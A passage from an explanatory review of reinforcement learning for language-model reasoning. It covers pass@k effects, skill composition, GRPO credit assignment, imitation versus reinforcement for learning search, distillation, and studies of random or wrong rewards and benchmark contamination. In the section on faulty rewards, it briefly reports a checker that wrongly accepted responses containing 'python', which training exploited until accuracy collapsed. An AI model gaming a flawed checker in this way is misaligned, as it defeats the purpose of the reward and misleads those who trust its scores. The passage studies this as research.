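Some results from 2026 agree with Yue and colleagues. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested five models on three mathematics benchmarks and found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then added short rounds in which each model imitated a teacher model's solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. With reinforcement learning after each round, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that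 of the base models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in a small run with Qwen3-14B, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points but pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

The main reply is that reinforcement learning can combine old skills into new ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual functions but withheld their combinations, and report that it learned to combine them during reinforcement learning. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could solve problems with more numbers than they had seen in training, and with new arrangements of operations. The models mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones.

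Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could examine the process more closely because they controlled all of the model's training data. They trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by applying fixed rules one at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a target letter within 256 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest test groups, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterward, it solved problems from these groups within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rules in one step, although its earlier training contained only one rule per step.

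The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits within 128 tokens. For example, B XOR B is always 0, so A XOR (B XOR B) is just A, and a model can write this in one step instead of two. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too long to solve step by step, the starting model rarely succeeded in 1,024 attempts. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the respective sets within 16 attempts, always with valid shortcuts. It also applied one kind of shortcut that training had neither shown nor required, but it never used another kind with a different structure.

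These are new procedures, but the starting models failed partly because of the token limits. With a higher limit, they might have solved the same problems one step at a time. Reinforcement learning added a shorter method built from steps the models could already perform.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can fail to teach a model to combine operations it has already learned. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. None of the models solved any of 150 test problems that combined the operations, even with 64 attempts per problem. After GRPO training, two of the three still solved none.

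The third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48% on its first attempt. Its logs showed that it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which evidently gave reward enough successes to reinforce. The others needed some imitation training first. After training on 100 worked combinations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of test problems on its first attempt, and GRPO raised that to 45%. GRPO also raised pass@64 from 18% to 48%, so it did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning extended models' ability from two-part problems to longer ones, but didn't teach combination to models that had seen no examples of it.

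The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. When the model had first learned to imitate solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only its success rate within a few attempts.

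These findings are compatible because training needs some successes to reward, but those successes don't have to be on the problems the model eventually learns to solve. Rewarding success on easier problems can strengthen steps and shortcuts that later combine into solutions the base model would almost never sample. The experiments don't show how far this can go, since none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters and many of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

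### Why useless text survives

The same process can preserve text that does nothing, because GRPO gives every token of a winning rollout the same credit. Abdulsalam and colleagues worked out what this means for any feature of a trace, such as a phrase. If n of G rollouts succeed, and the phrase appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the net push on it has the same sign as

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

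Reward makes a phrase more common when the phrase appears in a larger share of successes than of failures. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and "let me double-check" appears in both of them and in three of the six failures. The difference between the shares is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the phrase becomes more common whether or not any checking helped.

Such a coincidence averages out over many groups, but a useless phrase can also regularly accompany a useful step. A model that has already detected that 43 misses the target might tend to write "Wait" before it backtracks. Rollouts that backtrack succeed more often, so training reinforces "Wait" along with the backtracking, even if the model would have backtracked without it.

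A line can also stop being useful. Early in training, a model may need to write "30 − 25 = 5" before it can use the 5, but later it may be able to do the subtraction within the network. Rollouts with and without the line then succeed equally often, so reward does not push the model to drop it. If every rollout contains the line, both shares equal 1 and their difference is zero, so this comparison would not discourage even a harmful line. The penalty for drifting from the reference model also helps preserve earlier behaviors.

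Reward removes text that makes failure more likely, provided that some rollouts leave it out. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with a method that imitates successful rollouts. Imitation preserved many invalid steps that appeared in successful rollouts, while GRPO kept those steps rare because they also appeared in failed ones.

A tight length limit can also discourage otherwise harmless text, because a model that runs out of tokens gets no reward. Gandhi and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per response, and their Qwen model eventually stopped commenting on its failed attempts. R1-Zero had up to 65,536 tokens, so an unnecessary "Wait" had little effect on whether it could finish its response.

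## Learning to search by imitation and by reinforcement

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, avoids this limit because it trains the model to reproduce text from another source, such as a person, a program or a stronger model. What the model learns about search depends on what that text contains.

One solution to a Countdown puzzle with target 32 is 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32. It contains no failed attempts, so a model trained to imitate it gets no example of what to write after reaching a wrong result such as 43. A search trace includes failed attempts, but the teacher made them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own mistakes, and reward favors whatever helps it recover from them.

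### Why clean solutions may not teach backtracking

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that this difference can be very large in a simple setting. They treat reasoning as finding a path through a graph. One edge leads from the start to a fork with W branches, and the target lies at the end of one branch. Each branch contains K "diamonds" in a row, linked by single edges. A diamond is a pair of points joined by L parallel edges.

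The model picks each move from a table of probabilities that depend only on which edge it just crossed and in which direction. After pretraining, it is equally likely to take any edge at its current point, including the one it just crossed.

Imitating shortest paths makes the forward moves certain. But a shortest path never goes backward, so imitation doesn't change the pretrained probabilities for a model that is facing backward. A model that has followed a wrong branch to its end must make two right choices to get back through each diamond, with probabilities L/(L + 1) and 1/(L + 1). If it gets either wrong, it faces forward again and runs back to the dead end. With L = 5, it gets through one diamond with probability 5/6 × 1/6 = 5/36. With three diamonds, it gets out on about one try in 373. Wei and Kim put the expected search time at Θ(WL^K), meaning that it grows in proportion to W times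 L to the power K.

In the reinforcement learning version, each rollout continues until it reaches the target, then receives a reward of 1 minus a penalty for every step taken. Since every rollout in this graph eventually reaches the target, only the length penalty varies between rollouts, so training favors models that leave wrong branches quickly. Wei and Kim prove that both forward and backward moves become almost certain, which cuts the expected time to Θ(WK). In their simulation, with 15 branches of 15 diamonds, the time fell to about 900 steps.

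Training can at first discourage backward moves in the middle of a branch, because a model facing backward there may have turned around by accident on its way to the target and should turn forward again. Once the model moves forward reliably, if it is facing backward, it is nearly always returning from a dead end, so reward favors continuing backward.

Imitation also works if the traces include the missing moves. A freshly pretrained model that imitates the traces of the model trained by reinforcement also reaches Θ(WK).

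The proofs assume that pretraining has taught the model the graph exactly, that the choice of branch at the fork stays random, and that each update uses only the sign of an average over all possible rollouts. Two other assumptions matter more for language models. First, each situation has its own entries in the table, so practice at going forward can't affect going backward. It could in a neural network, where the same weights handle both. Second, the model has no memory and can't see the target, while a language model can read both the question and its own earlier attempts. If an outside program supplies the memory by blocking any move the model has already made, the search time after imitating shortest paths drops to Θ(WKL), and the exponential gap disappears.

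### Stream of Search

Researchers were training models on search traces before o1 appeared. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on search traces for 500,000 Countdown problems. Programs wrote the traces using 12 search strategies, and only about 57% of the traces found a solution. A second model was trained on solutions to the same problems that contained only correct steps. On puzzles with new sets of numbers, the model trained on search traces solved 51% and the second model solved 26%.

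The search-trained model did more than reproduce the searches in its training data, since its traces didn't closely match any single one of the 12 strategies used there. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) reports that the model could also continue from the opening steps of a correct solution, although its training data had no such starting points.

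Stream of Search then trained the model further on its own attempts, either by having it imitate its successful traces over several rounds or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, short traces. Each method raised accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original traces had failed to solve, and about 4% of a set that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

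However, the comparison gave the model trained on search traces an advantage. It could try many combinations in up to 4,096 tokens, while the model trained on clean solutions got one attempt.

### One long search or many short attempts

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of small model, trained from scratch, using equal computation for each. One kind learned from depth-first search traces and wrote one long trace. The other learned from the clean solutions extracted from those traces and made many separate attempts, succeeding if any of them was right.

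The computation needed for a trace grows faster than its length, because the model compares each token it produces with all the earlier ones in the same text. These comparisons take about eight times as much computation for one trace of 4,096 tokens as for eight traces of 512, even though the total number of tokens is the same.

The direct model did better than the backtracking model at every budget on Countdown, but worse on hard Sudoku boards, which have only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. However, the direct model depended on a program to pick out its correct attempts, which is reasonable for puzzles whose answers are easy to check. When Qin and colleagues instead took its most common Countdown answer, it did about as well as with one attempt.

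The backtracking model did poorly on Countdown partly because of the depth-first program it was trained to imitate. It tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the program, whereas the direct model needed no more than ten attempts for most of the problems it could solve. Increasing model size helped the direct model but not the backtracking model, which was already close to the 57% of problems that the program could solve.

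The traces were also wordier than necessary. Another model, trained on traces that skipped one intermediate step, solved 124 of 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original. It could evidently do the missing step within the network.

The difference between the games seems to come from the depth of the search. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three steps, while these Sudoku boards take 50 to 60. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes three steps without error on 73% of attempts but 55 steps on only 0.3%. Backtracking can keep the steps before a mistake, which a fresh attempt throws away. When Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by joining two Countdown puzzles into one, the direct model's lead shrank or reversed. Starting the Sudoku boards with ten more cells filled in reduced the backtracking model's lead at one model size, but the result was unclear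 at a smaller size.

The team then applied GRPO to the Countdown models, using problems the models had already trained on. The backtracking model's accuracy rose to nearly 70%, well above its teacher's, and its pattern of mistakes became less like the teacher's. At equal computation, it now roughly matched the direct model's performance before GRPO. After GRPO, the direct model solved a little over 40% of problems on its first attempt, mostly ones it could previously solve within 64 attempts. But its attempts became so similar that extra ones added little, much like the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in larger models.

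Imitation therefore taught the backtracking model to recover from errors but also gave it a poor search order, which reinforcement learning improved. The team ran GRPO only on Countdown, so it is unclear whether the same would happen on Sudoku.

### How much backtracking to show

If the best amount of backtracking depends on the task, the best amount to include in the training traces should too. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on eight kinds of puzzle. Scores improved on most of them, but the traces usually stayed linear, without backtracking. On Countdown the model did backtrack, though it often redid the whole calculation instead of finding the error.

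The team next collected short traces from these trained models, used them to fine-tune fresh copies of the original model, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This helped on nearly every task. It couldn't help on Sudoku, because the first round had produced no correct traces to imitate. (On other tasks, traces with wrong answers often helped too, but traces paired with the wrong puzzles ruined the later training.)

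For three of the tasks, the researchers then wrote traces with a fixed number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the trace enters a wrong branch, returns to the last sound decision and continues. The table gives final accuracy after imitation and reinforcement learning on two of the tasks, both games. In the third and fourth columns of results, the number of backtracks per trace differs between the two games.

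| Task and model | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Countdown) or 5 (Sudoku) | 3 (Countdown) or 10 (Sudoku) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Qwen 7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown, Llama 3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
| Sudoku, Qwen 3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen 7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku, Llama 3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

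On ARC-1D, where the model has to infer a rule for transforming a row of cells, all three models did best with no backtracks, scoring 90% to 94%. The team concludes that harder problems need more backtracking in the training traces. The Countdown results are good evidence that the number of backtracks matters, since one was best for every model and three were worse than none for both Qwen models. The evidence that the best number depends on difficulty is weaker because it comes from three tasks, and the smaller Qwen model's two scores of zero on Sudoku suggest that training was unstable.

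### Copying a stronger model

Outside puzzles, there is usually no program that can write search traces, so developers train a model to imitate those of a stronger model, which is called distillation. *DeepSeek-R1* compares this with direct reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained only to imitate 800,000 samples produced with R1.

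This result is useful to anyone with a limited budget, but it doesn't show that imitation works better than reinforcement. The traces came from a much larger model that had itself learned through reinforcement, so the distilled model benefited from that training. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RLVR in their tests, also raised the share of problems a 7-billion-parameter model could solve given many attempts. We would expect this if the teacher's traces contain methods that the student would hardly ever sample.

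The ranking also depends on how well each method is carried out. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model distilled from R1 with DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained from the same base model with a later reinforcement learning recipe. The DAPO model averaged 93.6% on three mathematics tests and the distilled model 91.4%, a small margin on tests that are easier than AIME. The distilled model scored 94.3% on MATH-500 in DeepSeek's evaluation but 90.2% in the later one, so the evaluation method may matter as much as the training method.

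A student model may need far fewer than 800,000 samples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces from a Google reasoning model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%, although a grading model judged only 53.6% of the training solutions correct. Training on the full pool of 59,000 traces gave 53.3%, or one more problem out of 30.

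Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the 1,000 traces only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion. This is plausible, because so few traces can't teach much mathematics, but they might teach a model to keep working and to check its results.

Later work found limits to what so few traces can do. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, sorted the AIME 2024 problems by difficulty. Training on about 1,000 R1-style traces raised accuracy on medium problems from about 10% to 90%, whichever branch of mathematics the traces came from. On hard problems, accuracy reached only about 25%, then rose slowly with more data and leveled off near 65%, even for a model trained on about a million traces. Models that used large-scale reinforcement learning or outside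 tools did better. The contrast between medium and hard problems is partly a result of the sorting, because the team based the categories on the scores of models like these.

Sun and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the hard problems to the number of steps that must all succeed. They split one geometry problem into four parts. A version of s1 trained on R1's traces solved the first two parts 100% of the time, the third 87.5% and the fourth 37.5%. These rates multiply to 33%, close to the 37.5% of attempts on which it solved the whole problem. Copying R1's style had not made the model reliable at the last part. Model size may also be a limit, since *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites evidence that models with up to 3 billion parameters often learn more from short traces than from long ones.

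The s1 team also reported that their model improved when software added "Wait" each time it tried to finish, making it deliberate longer. This raised its AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the relationship between length and accuracy came from cutting traces short, which forces early answers. Adding "Wait" more than four times made s1 switch back and forth between answers. A model distilled from R1 kept its answer about 99% of the time after one "Wait". R1-Zero, by contrast, had learned to write longer traces while its accuracy was rising. A model can thus imitate the appearance of long deliberation without gaining much from extra length.

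### What the training route can tell us

Whether a model really searches or has only learned a verbal habit depends on what it does with its alternatives and evaluations. Models trained by imitation and by reinforcement can do the same thing with them. In Wei and Kim's graph, the distilled model ends up with practically the same move probabilities as its teacher, so if one of them searches, the other does too. Neither is goal-directed, even though the teacher learned by reinforcement, because the target affects only when the walk stops.

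Imitation can also teach a model to act on the results of its checks. The programs behind Stream of Search stop when a result equals the target and otherwise continue. To predict the next line across many puzzles, a model trained on their traces has to compare the result with the target. If every trace turned back after the first attempt, the model could learn to turn back without comparing anything. Variety in the training problems makes such shortcuts less useful. This fits with *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), which reports that models trained by imitation generalized to considerably harder tasks when the training data combined varied prompts with chains of thought.

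Training by imitation gives some reason to expect unnecessary backtracking, because a student that imitates a search trace learns to write the teacher's mistake as well as the correction. It may start with 30 + 25 and then turn back because the teacher did, even if it could have gone straight to 8 × 4. Reinforcement learning with a penalty or tight limit on length discourages such detours, and Qin and colleagues' model moved away from its teacher's mistakes.

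Training often combines imitation and reinforcement, as it did for R1. Even a base model's training data may include other models' reasoning from the web. To rule this out, DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. Copied reasoning traces are therefore an unlikely source of the improvement, but the scores don't show how much of the model's output was search.

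## Why random and wrong rewards can raise scores

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores even when the rewards don't depend on whether its answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that specializes in mathematics, and assigned rewards by coin toss instead of with a checking program. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards.

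A reward is spurious if it is unrelated to correctness, like a coin toss, or if it favors wrong answers. Researchers still disagree about why spurious rewards can raise scores. The answer affects how much we can conclude from a rise in scores, or in backtracking and checking, during ordinary training.

### Five rewards

The team trained the model for 300 steps with each of several rewards, starting from 49.4% accuracy each time.

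| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 points |
| Format | it puts any answer at all in the box for final answers | 13.8 points |

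When rewards were random, accuracy rose by 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 70% or 0.1%, though the speed of improvement varied. The model stayed unchanged only when the chance was zero.

Other model families responded differently. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards. Llama models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

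### Python that no computer ran

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, and gave the correct answer, 3√13. Its responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with rewards assigned by coin toss raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

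If every response had become as accurate as those with code, overall accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. This estimate is rough because the model may use code on easier problems. But Shao and colleagues also tracked individual problems and found that, on average, 58% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from ordinary language to code. They also produced much of the improvement without training by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

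Writing code explains only part of these gains. When the team withheld the reward from any response containing the word "python", the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward still raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before. Rewarding the model just for avoiding heavy repetition also helped.

With correct rewards, by contrast, the use of code rose quickly at first, then fell as the model became more accurate in ordinary language. We would expect this if correct rewards favored whichever method worked better at the time.

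### How wrong rewards can still inform

For each problem, the incorrect reward favors one particular wrong answer, the one the model gives most often. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these answers are close to the right one, so reaching them takes mostly sound reasoning. The response must also state its answer in a form the checker can read.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, supports the idea that the incorrect reward is informative. The model wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, although it was right 61.5% of the time without code and only 39.9% with it. Training with the incorrect reward made it use less code, as training with correct rewards did.

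Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describe a simple way to measure the information left in a reward that makes random errors. Suppose a checker rejects a fraction r of correct answers and accepts a fraction w of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns w, so the advantage of being correct is

J = 1 − r − w

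If the checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, J is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is still positive, so reward still favors correct answers. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. With no flips it reached 75.9%. Some models tolerate fewer flips, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

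Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In another of the survey's experiments, a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

When a coin toss decides the reward, J is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. By this measure, a model should learn nothing from random rewards, so the gain of 21.4 points needs another explanation.

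### Why coin tosses should cancel

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so random rewards discourage about as many responses as they encourage. If coin flips reward four of eight rollouts, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. When most of the eight are correct, most of the discouraged ones are correct too. Each response is equally likely to get either advantage, so its average advantage is zero. The fact that most reinforced responses are correct therefore doesn't explain why random rewards work.

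Shao and colleagues propose that a safety limit in GRPO upsets this balance. The algorithm uses each batch of rollouts for several updates, eight in their runs. During these updates, it tracks how far each token's probability has moved:

ratio = current probability ÷ probability when the model wrote the rollout

The algorithm "clips" the ratio, here at 0.8 and 1.2, to keep updates small. A token in a rewarded rollout gets no further upward push once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token in an unrewarded rollout gets no further downward push once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping never blocks a push back toward the starting probability. With random rewards, the average pushes are therefore as follows.

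| Ratio | Push after heads | Push after tails | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Up | Down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Down | Down |

Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the token never reaches the downward push beyond that limit, but it can still get the upward push if it falls below 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024 and can easily cross either one. On this account, clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing code, which happens to raise its scores.

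To test this, the team trained the model with coin-toss rewards and no clipping, either by removing the limit or by making only one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1. The consistent gains disappeared. However, the runs with one update per batch made only an eighth as many updates in total, so they may have trained too little. Runs without the limit varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

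### Is the bias large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. The upper clipping limit affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

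The 17-fold difference is weaker evidence against the clipping account than it seems, because it compares the sizes of the two effects but not their directions. With random rewards, the larger effect points up as often as down and averages out, while a small bias in a constant direction could accumulate over hundreds of updates. The training runs are better evidence because they show that gains don't require clipping, though they don't show that clipping has no effect. Chen and colleagues found that clipping makes the model's choices more predictable, while training without it makes them more varied. Accuracy could improve with either change.

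Chen and colleagues instead emphasize the strength of the model. If c of G rollouts are correct, they calculate that random rewards cost the correct rollouts, on average,

c(G − c) ÷ G

in reward above the group's mean, compared with correct rewards. With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. They argue that strong models therefore suffer less from random rewards and are more likely to improve.

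This helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why random rewards would improve them. The loss in the formula equals the average benefit that correct rewards would have provided. A strong model loses less because it had less to gain from the group. The formula also gives a loss of 1.75 for a weak model with two correct rollouts.

The team's experiments show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with coin-toss rewards and no clipping, although its training broke down around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when the team replaced its training problems with harder ones from past AIME exams.

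### A low starting score

Some of the improvement reflects how poorly Qwen2.5-Math-7B did with its default prompt. When Shao and colleagues replaced that prompt with "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training. That is within about two points of its score after training on random rewards. Not every meaningless prompt helped, but a model this sensitive to its prompt can score much higher without learning any mathematics.

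The chat template, a standard set of markers around the user's message and the model's reply, had a similar effect. A base model may do worse with the template because it hasn't learned to use it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the template sharply lowered the accuracy of the Qwen base models, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

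Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least outperform a base model given a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training. This is a sensible minimum. The gain from random rewards looks much smaller when the base model is given the best simple prompt instead of the default one.

### Memorized problems

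Wu and colleagues also suspected that the difference between Qwen and Llama came from contamination, meaning that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 problems and their solutions. To check, they gave each model the first 60% of every problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

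In one case, the related Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It continued with the actual question, whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. The opening words aren't enough to work out the rest of the question. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of 100 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2% of them correctly.

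The team then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps. Exact answers had many decimal places, so the correct reward gave partial credit for coming close. Correct rewards steadily improved the model until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding the opposite of the correct verdict quickly ruined performance.

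This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500, and good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic. It doesn't fully show whether the gains come from memorized answers or better methods, because long calculations are not only newer to the model than competition problems but also offer less choice of approach, so there may be no better method for training to amplify. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it wasn't relying only on stored answers. But it stopped using code when they reworded the problems, so it may also have memorized how to solve problems of a familiar form.

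Results on harder exams were similar. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release, the gains from spurious rewards mostly disappeared. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

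*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for signs of memorization inside the network. It concludes that two groups of layers, which it calls "Functional Anchor" and "Structural Adapter" layers, cause a switch from reasoning to recall during training on spurious rewards. However, the study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. A model could also start to answer a question correctly because it learned the answer format or used code more often, so the layers may have more to do with improvement in general than with memory.

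### Gains on newly generated problems

Memorized answers can't explain every gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train checkpoints saved at different points in OLMo-2-7B's original training. They tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

Their most informative experiment compared two checkpoints. One came from the end of the main stage of pretraining, on mostly web text. The other came from shortly afterward, when the model had begun training on selected, more task-focused material. Both learned from the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates. They did this once with rollouts from the earlier checkpoint and once with rollouts from the later one.

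| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical material, so the gain must depend partly on the model itself, not only on the quality of the rollouts. Mao and colleagues call this property reachability, the highest average performance a model can reach through a permitted kind of training within a fixed budget. They use the average gain from random rewards as a lower bound on how much a model can improve without any information about which answers are correct.

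The best results overstate that average. The jump from 13.5% to 80.0% came from the best of 16 runs, whose mean gain was 4.5 points. Identifying the best run also requires the correct answers, which the rewards were supposed to exclude. In a separate experiment with fresh rollouts during training, the later checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average, but four of its eight runs produced most of that gain. Across 12 checkpoints from the later stage of training, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

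Lucky runs can raise the average even when random updates cancel out. Suppose a model uses a good method on 5% of attempts, and random updates raise the logit for that method by 3 in half of the runs and lower it by 3 in the other half. The method's share becomes 51% in the runs where the logit rose and 0.3% in the runs where it fell, for an average of 26%. The average rises because the share could fall by at most 5 points but could rise by much more. If the share started at 65%, the same changes would give 97% and 8%, for an average of 53%. Chance alone therefore doesn't easily explain why Qwen's use of code consistently rose from 65%. A bias toward common behavior, whether from clipping or something else, would explain it better.

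Mao and colleagues also trained a checkpoint on prompts whose questions were strings of random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

The model couldn't have learned to solve the training questions, because there were none. The instruction may have led it to write in the style of a worked solution, and training may have made it do so more reliably. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of producing answers. That would be useful, but it would be a much smaller change than learning to reason.

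### Backtracking and checking without a control

These results weaken the common argument that if backtracking and scores rise together during training, reward must have taught the model to backtrack because backtracking helps solve problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code also rose along with its scores, even though the reward was random. A model that often writes "let me check" might likewise come to write it almost always, without any reward for successful checks.

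To test whether backtracking increases because it is useful, an experimenter can train the same model on the same problems with random rewards, and again with format rewards. In Countdown, the experimenter could start with a Llama model already trained on Gandhi and colleagues' traces to backtrack and check its work, then compare the effects of correct and random rewards on newly generated puzzles. If backtracking rose equally in both cases, its usefulness wouldn't explain the rise. If it rose only with correct rewards, and mostly on puzzles where a first attempt tends to fail, there would be much stronger evidence that it rose because it was useful.

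Gupta and Joshi recommend both controls, along with tests on several families of models and on problems published after the models were trained. Few studies test this broadly. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

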